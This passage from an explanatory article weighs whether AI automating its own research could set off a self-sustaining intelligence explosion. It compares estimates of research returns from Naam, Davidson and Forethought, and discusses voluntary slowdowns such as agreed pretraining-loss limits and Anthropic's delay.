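The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure instead of threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If research effort had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would be about 22%. Effort may well have grown that fast, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Two of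 the paper's authors write in a research note published by METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training requires two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, total cost would fall only by half. Progress would speed up and then level off, so the feedback itself would produce an S-curve. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the research than at others. They also think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be confined to tasks with checkable answers than to extend across the economy.

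Profits from AI can also create a feedback loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a knowledge worker. It could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and the profits would pay for more chips. This would relax the limits on money and compute, though more slowly than better software would, since factories and power stations take years to build.

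### Naam and Davidson on parallel researchers

In September 2026 Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than the one between 9% and 15%. The two estimates could differ largely because of the productivity figure. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spreading those gains over the same 16 ECI points gives 2% to 4% per point, which means the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times as strong.

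One of Naam's reasons is that large increases in AI activity have produced much smaller increases in useful work. Researchers at OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Naam expects AI to automate its own research eventually, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent runaway growth unless there is a major new idea.

Tom Davidson of Forethought reaches a more open conclusion from a similar formula. In his *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Once AI has taken over software research, progress on fixed hardware accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calibrated such a model on past software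 progress and the growing number of human researchers behind it. Estimates from 2025 put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

The disagreement is about how much extra AI researchers working in parallel would add. According to Naam, the illustrative model in Forethought's paper assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much research. Naam argues that experiments with large groups of agents show much weaker returns. The agents finish many separate jobs faster, but their ability to solve harder problems rises only with the logarithm of their number, or more slowly.

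A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but each doubling takes 60% more research than the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes. In the last column, every tenfold increase in researchers adds as much output as the original team produced.

| Doubling | Output proportional to number of researchers | Output proportional to its square root | Output rises with its logarithm |
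|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 17.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 19.7 | 35.7 |

All three columns assume complete automation and the same difficulty of finding ideas, but growth accelerates only in the first. There is little evidence for choosing between them. Forethought's estimates come from human researchers, who may divide up work better than copies of one model. Naam's come mostly from today's agents working on fixed problems, and he says he wishes there were more data. His best-known counterexample is OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, for which about 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours, but nobody has shown how much about 1,000 agents would have achieved.

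Even the growth in the first column has a practical limit. Its doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to approach zero. That time can't approach zero if the loop includes a training run of several months, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

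Davidson's article gives another reason to doubt high values of r. Some algorithms help more at larger scales, so part of their measured benefit came from the extra compute that developers added after discovering them. On fixed hardware, these algorithms would have helped less. Davidson thinks the correction is small because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, so compute grows little between measurements. In one of his invented examples, which compares methods a year apart, the correction lowers the gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this is a drop of about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, making growth slow down instead of accelerate. The example is not evidence of the real value, and more frequent measurements would shrink the correction, but it shows that even a modest correction can matter when the best estimate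 is so close to the threshold.

In its study of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would halt progress within the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR has little confidence in this forecast because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own, so the study is evidence of a working feedback loop but not a self-sustaining one.

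### Slowing down by choice

AI companies may also slow down deliberately. In his OpenAI post on pretraining loss, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. They would specify in advance what they had to achieve before going further, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep pace.

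Such a limit could apply soon. OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, and the company's losses had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. At that pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 by March 2027. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between those two losses. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70, a chart of their losses would flatten there, just as it would if 0.70 were the irreducible loss.

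Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay will probably have little effect on overall AI progress, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped.

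A larger effect would need more companies to take part. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's earlier call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Noahpinion argues that even halving the pace of progress would only delay an intelligence explosion from, say, 2028 to 2030. That is right if the threshold is fixed and work continues at half speed, but an agreed limit like the one Pachocki proposes would hold until its conditions were met.

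A voluntary pause would flatten the capability curve without showing that AI had reached a technical limit, much as the airspeed record stopped rising although faster flight was possible. Published results could flatten even if research continued. Anthropic has suspended general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, so its published ECI scores may stay flat while its internal models get better. Outsiders could distinguish a chosen halt from a technical limit only if companies reported the losses and scores of unreleased models, along with the compute that went into them. If each increase in compute still brought the expected improvement, the halt would be a decision, and growth could resume as soon as the companies reversed it.
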